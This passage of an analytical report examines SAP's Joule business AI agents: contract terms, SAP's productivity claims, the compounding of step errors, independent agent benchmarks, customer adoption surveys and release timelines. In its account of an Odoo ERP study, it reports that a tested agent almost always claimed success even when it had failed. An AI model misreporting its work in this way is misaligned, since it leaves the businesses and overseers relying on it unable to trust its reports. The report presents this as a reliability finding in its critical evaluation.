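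SAP also excludes output from its indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses or legal claims that a customer faces, though the indemnity still covers the AI technology. Despite this exclusion, a customer could still try to claim for breach of contract. The AI Terms set no amount for such a claim, so the result would depend on the rest of the contract and its governing law.

SAP's *Master Cloud Customer Agreement* (2025), a sample contract for American customers, includes the AI Terms as one of its schedules. Another schedule guarantees that the production system will be available 99.7% of the time each month. For each percentage point below that level, the customer can claim a credit worth 2% of the monthly fee. The guarantee covers only downtime, so it would not compensate the customer for an agent posting the wrong credit memos.

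## How reliable are the agents, and do customers use them?

SAP's contract sets a minimum uptime for its software but no minimum accuracy for its agents. Most of the figures SAP publishes about its agents concern time and effort. The broadest figure is in SAP's *AI Innovations Aim to Boost Business Productivity by up to 30 Percent*, from Sapphire in May 2025, and covers Joule, the agents and the company's other new AI products together. SAP did not explain whose productivity it had measured, on which tasks or against what baseline, so outsiders cannot check the 30%.

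The estimate for the Cash Management Agent is a little easier to trace. The agent compares bank statements with the company's books (reconciliation) and proposes transfers between accounts. In its autumn 2025 product guide, SAP estimated that the agent could save up to 70% of the time staff spend on manual reconciliation, citing "SAP research using customer data". The agent was not yet generally available, and SAP did not say how many customers it had studied or how much a typical customer could save. In its review of the following quarter, SAP applied the same 70% to the larger job of "overall cash management effort". If reconciliation takes half of a cash manager's time, saving 70% of it cuts the total by only 35%.

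SAP's claims for its accruals agent became more modest. An accrual is an entry for a cost that a company has incurred but not yet recorded as a bill. After Sapphire, Philipp Herzig wrote for SAP (2025) that the agent "reduces today's manual work by 90 percent". By January 2026, when the agent was in beta, SAP claimed up to 80% less effort for calculating accruals and up to 50% less for reviewing and posting them. SAP notes in its 2026 product reviews that all such benefits are estimates from customer case studies, its own benchmarks and other research.

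None of these figures is an error rate, and time saved can hide errors. Suppose an agent cuts reconciliation from ten hours a week to three but matches a few payments to the wrong invoices. If an accountant then spends four hours finding and reversing the mistakes, the real saving is three hours, not seven. SAP comes closer to measuring quality with its Expense Report Validation Agent, which it expects to increase first-pass approvals of expense reports by 24%. That figure still doesn't show how often the agent wrongly flags an expense or misses a problem.

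### How small errors add up

If an agent needs 20 steps to settle a dispute and gets each step right 98% of the time, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, assuming a mistake at one step doesn't affect the odds at another. About one dispute in three would contain an error. To get 95% of disputes entirely right, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

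Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster in difficult cases, such as customers with several accounts, more than 67% of disputes would be free of errors. Some errors also do no harm, because an agent whose search finds nothing can try a different search.

Automatic checks can improve the result. If software caught half of the wrong steps and the agent corrected them, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole job 82% of the time. Catching nine in ten would raise the whole job's success rate to 96%. But software can catch only the mistakes that a rule can recognise, such as a customer number that does not exist. It is much harder to write a rule that catches an unjustified credit memo.

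If a person approved the agent's work at the end, 33 of 100 disputes would reach the reviewer with an error. A reviewer who spotted 80% of these would send back 26, leaving 7 wrong entries in the accounts instead of 33. Staff would have to rework the 26, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

Companies also need an agent to handle the same task correctly every time. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to measure this. Its first page lists all four authors as working for SAP Labs. The paper distinguishes pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, from pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all of them. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its pass@8 is almost 100%, but its pass^8 is only about 43%. Pass@k may suit a programmer who can throw away failed drafts,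 but pass^k is more relevant to a company whose agent pays invoices, because each payment has to be correct.

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that companies' compliance and audit rules require repeatable, explainable behaviour, so occasional success is not enough. Testing for this is expensive because researchers have to run each task many times, and they must also account for each user's permissions. The paper reviews other people's tests and gives no results for Joule.

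SAP has promised more than its published evidence supports. In the review of the first quarter of 2026, its chief AI officer, Jonathan von Rueden, described agents and humans as the only "non-deterministic operators" of business software, meaning they may respond differently to the same situation. But he also promised that SAP's agents would deliver "trustworthy, repeatable, and auditable results every time". He gave no pass^k score or similar figure, and the AI Agent Index had found no published test results either.

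Since late 2025, SAP has offered customers a preview environment where they can test changes to Joule before these reach their live systems. They get two weeks to test updates to Joule's framework and four weeks for updates to its content.

### Tests of Joule and of similar agents

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Joule's business agents. Heisler, Reisinger and Fischer (2025), in *Evaluating SAP Joule for Code Generation*, tested Joule as a programming assistant. They gave it 164 short JavaScript exercises and ran its code against prepared tests. Joule solved 132 (80.49%) and ranked fifth among 30 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tied for first with 85.98%.

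This is a respectable score, but it is weak evidence of how well a dispute or cash agent would perform. Each exercise came with complete instructions and did not require permissions, a search of company records or a series of actions. The researchers had to type the prompts by hand, so they took only one answer per exercise and could not measure how consistent the results would be across repeated attempts. They also tested a version from October 2024, the month SAP announced its first agents.

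Tests of other products are closer to the work SAP intends its agents to do. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) set up a fictional company in Odoo, another supplier's ERP system. Their agent ran on either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 and wrote its own code to work in the system. In one task, one customer wanted 40 office chairs within seven days and another wanted 30 within ten. The agent had to allocate stock and arrange production while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%. A separate program then compared the database with the correct outcome.

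On ten easy tasks, such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest supplier, the agent reliably scored above 80% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its performance broke down as tasks involved more decisions and constraints. When told to buy only from American suppliers, it searched supplier names for words such as "American" instead of checking addresses. In another task, it assumed that water-damaged circuit boards must be in a fridge, found no such location in the system and concluded that someone had thrown them away.

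The agent almost always reported success, even when it had failed. Odoo rejected badly formed entries but accepted poor decisions and breaches of company policy, so the agent received no sign that anything was wrong.

The scores themselves do not apply to Joule, because Ivanov and colleagues gave their agent little documentation and no ready-made business tools, whereas SAP gives Joule skills and the Knowledge Graph. Newer models have also replaced the two they used.

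*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested newer models with ready-made tools. Its authors work for Salesforce, an SAP rival. The 555 tasks come from nine business areas, including payments, retail and customer support. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes artificial business records. The agent passes only if its reply, its actions and the final records meet all the task's requirements.

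The 16 systems passed between 64.32% and 83.60% of the tasks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash in first place. For the four systems checked, grading only the replies would have overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. In one case, an agent gave a satisfactory reply but had processed a $15.50 purchase twice. The error showed only in the final records, where the customer had received double the loyalty points.

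Banerjee and colleagues also ran the test three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed an average of 85.53% of the tasks per run, but only 78.20% succeeded in all three. If every task had been equally hard and the errors independent, about 63% would have. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which helps a company that can identify them in advance and assign them to its staff.

The results also show that restrictions on an agent can prevent only some of its failures. Of the 555 tasks, 165 included explicit prohibitions, such as a ban on changing another customer's records. Agents complied with the prohibitions in 91.2% of attempts at these tasks but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. Nearly three-quarters of the failures involved no forbidden act, so delegated permissions would not prevent them.

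Better models may not solve the problem quickly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, one of them a customer-service simulation, running each task five times. The researchers found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, despite large gains in accuracy. Many models still did worse when an instruction was merely reworded. In the customer-service test, the most common violation was making incorrect charges or refunds.

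Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. A company that stops reviewing its agent's proposals therefore needs better evidence of reliability than it did when a person approved each proposal.

### Who uses SAP's AI?

The most informative figures on use come from DSAG, the association of SAP's customers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Between 8 December 2025 and 21 January 2026, DSAG (2026) surveyed one person at each of 198 member companies. It found that 43% of the companies, or about 85, had implemented AI use cases. These companies reported the following stages, and the percentages show that many were at more than one stage at once:

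| Stage | With other suppliers' products | With SAP products |
|---|---|---|
| In production or use | 77% | 3% |
| In testing | 65% | 8% |
| Proof of concept | 62% | 26% |

Two or three of the 85 companies (3 per cent) were using SAP's AI in production. The question covered all of SAP's AI, so the number using Joule agents may have been even smaller. About 22 companies were testing an SAP product in a proof of concept, which suggests some interest despite the low production figure.

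DSAG's chairman, Jens Hungershausen, urged readers to consider who took part and how much the use cases differ in complexity. A company can introduce a standard chatbot more easily than AI that works inside its ERP system, but both could count as a use case. Large companies were also less well represented than in the 2025 survey, which SAP had sent out. Nearly three-quarters of the companies were headquartered in Germany, so the result may not hold for SAP's customers elsewhere. Several of the finance agents were also still in beta at the time of the survey.

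DSAG blames complicated licensing and varied systems for much of the reluctance. Many members run SAP software on their own premises or have customised it heavily, and they could make only limited use of SAP's new AI functions. Of the companies surveyed, 56% used S/4HANA on their own premises, 17% used its private-cloud edition and 5% its public-cloud edition. Still, 16% planned medium or high investment in AI on SAP's technology platform, up from 2% in 2024.

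SAP's own figure is very different. In mid-2025, Herzig wrote that 34,000 customers were using SAP Business AI. That label covered more than 230 AI scenarios, including software that reads scanned documents, so the figure is not a count of companies running agents. SAP did not say how much a customer had to use a product to be counted. Both figures can be right, since a company may have an AI feature switched on in its travel software without considering it an AI use case.

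The customer stories from October 2026 name more companies but report few results. In SAP (2026), Christian Klein said that the Autonomous Enterprise "has arrived" and cited Novartis, Morgan Foods, Nestlé and PwC. But Christoph Buerki, head of procurement at Novartis, described his company's use of the Joule Sourcing Assistant as a recently launched pilot and called agents taking over manual work a "vision". Bown (2026), in *How Joule Work and SAP Business AI Platform Are Powering the Next*, described Reinhausen, which makes equipment for electricity grids and is adding automation because demand is growing by 20% a year and skilled workers are scarce. Those are good reasons to try agents, but they don't show how well the agents work.

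In its review of the second quarter of 2026, SAP gave more concrete accounts:

| Customer | What it uses | Result reported by SAP |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch Digital | Joule for Developers, a programming assistant | 20% higher developer productivity |
| LC Waikiki, a fashion retailer | A personnel agent built on Joule | Processes take 40% to 60% less time |
| Aeropuertos Argentina, an airport operator | An agent for winter operations | Direct costs down 16%, administrative effort down 90% |
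| PwC | A tax tool built with SAP's AI Foundation | One client handles VAT on international transfers 60% more efficiently |

SAP does not describe any of these four examples as a pilot, and the results are more useful than an "up to" estimate because they come from identifiable organisations. However, SAP chose the examples and published no error rates for them. None involves one of its ready-made finance agents.

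### Did the agents arrive on time?

SAP delivered some products on schedule and others late. The table compares its 2025 plans with the status it later reported:

| Product | General availability planned for | Status SAP later reported |
|---|---|---|
| Agent builder in Joule Studio | Q4 2025 | Generally available in Q4 2025 |
| Accounting Accruals Agent | Q3 2025 | Beta in Q4 2025 |
| Dispute Resolution Agent | Q3 2025 | Beta in Q1 2026, for the public-cloud edition |
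| Receipt Analysis Agent | Q4 2025 | Early-adopter release in Q4 2025 |
| Expense Report Validation Agent | Q4 2025 | Generally available in the Q1 2026 review |
| Cash Management Agent | Q1 2026 | Beta in Q4 2025 |

It is unclear whether the Cash Management Agent was released on schedule. Enterprise DNA, a data-training company, reported that the agent became generally available in the first quarter of 2026, but SAP did not list the agent in its reviews of that quarter or the next.

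In the review of the first quarter of 2026, SAP counted "over 30 specialized agents", fewer than the 40 that Herzig had forecast for the end of 2025. The count jumped to 224 that May, likely in large part because most of the agents and assistants were, according to Forrester, in a mixture of general availability, early-adopter and preview releases. Forrester judged SAP's vision credible but its execution partial. It advised customers to pilot individual products and set criteria for going ahead before making SAP the basis of their AI strategy.

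SAP released Joule Work in October, within the period Forrester had expected for the desktop version. According to クラウド Watch's *SAPジャパン、自律型エンタープライズ向けAI基盤を強化* (2026), SAP's Japanese subsidiary began offering standard agents for core business work on 1 December.

Price may soon affect use as well. SAP made the software that runs Joule agents free until 31 December 2026 to encourage customers to try them. As of Forrester's assessment in May, SAP had not disclosed what customers would pay after that date.
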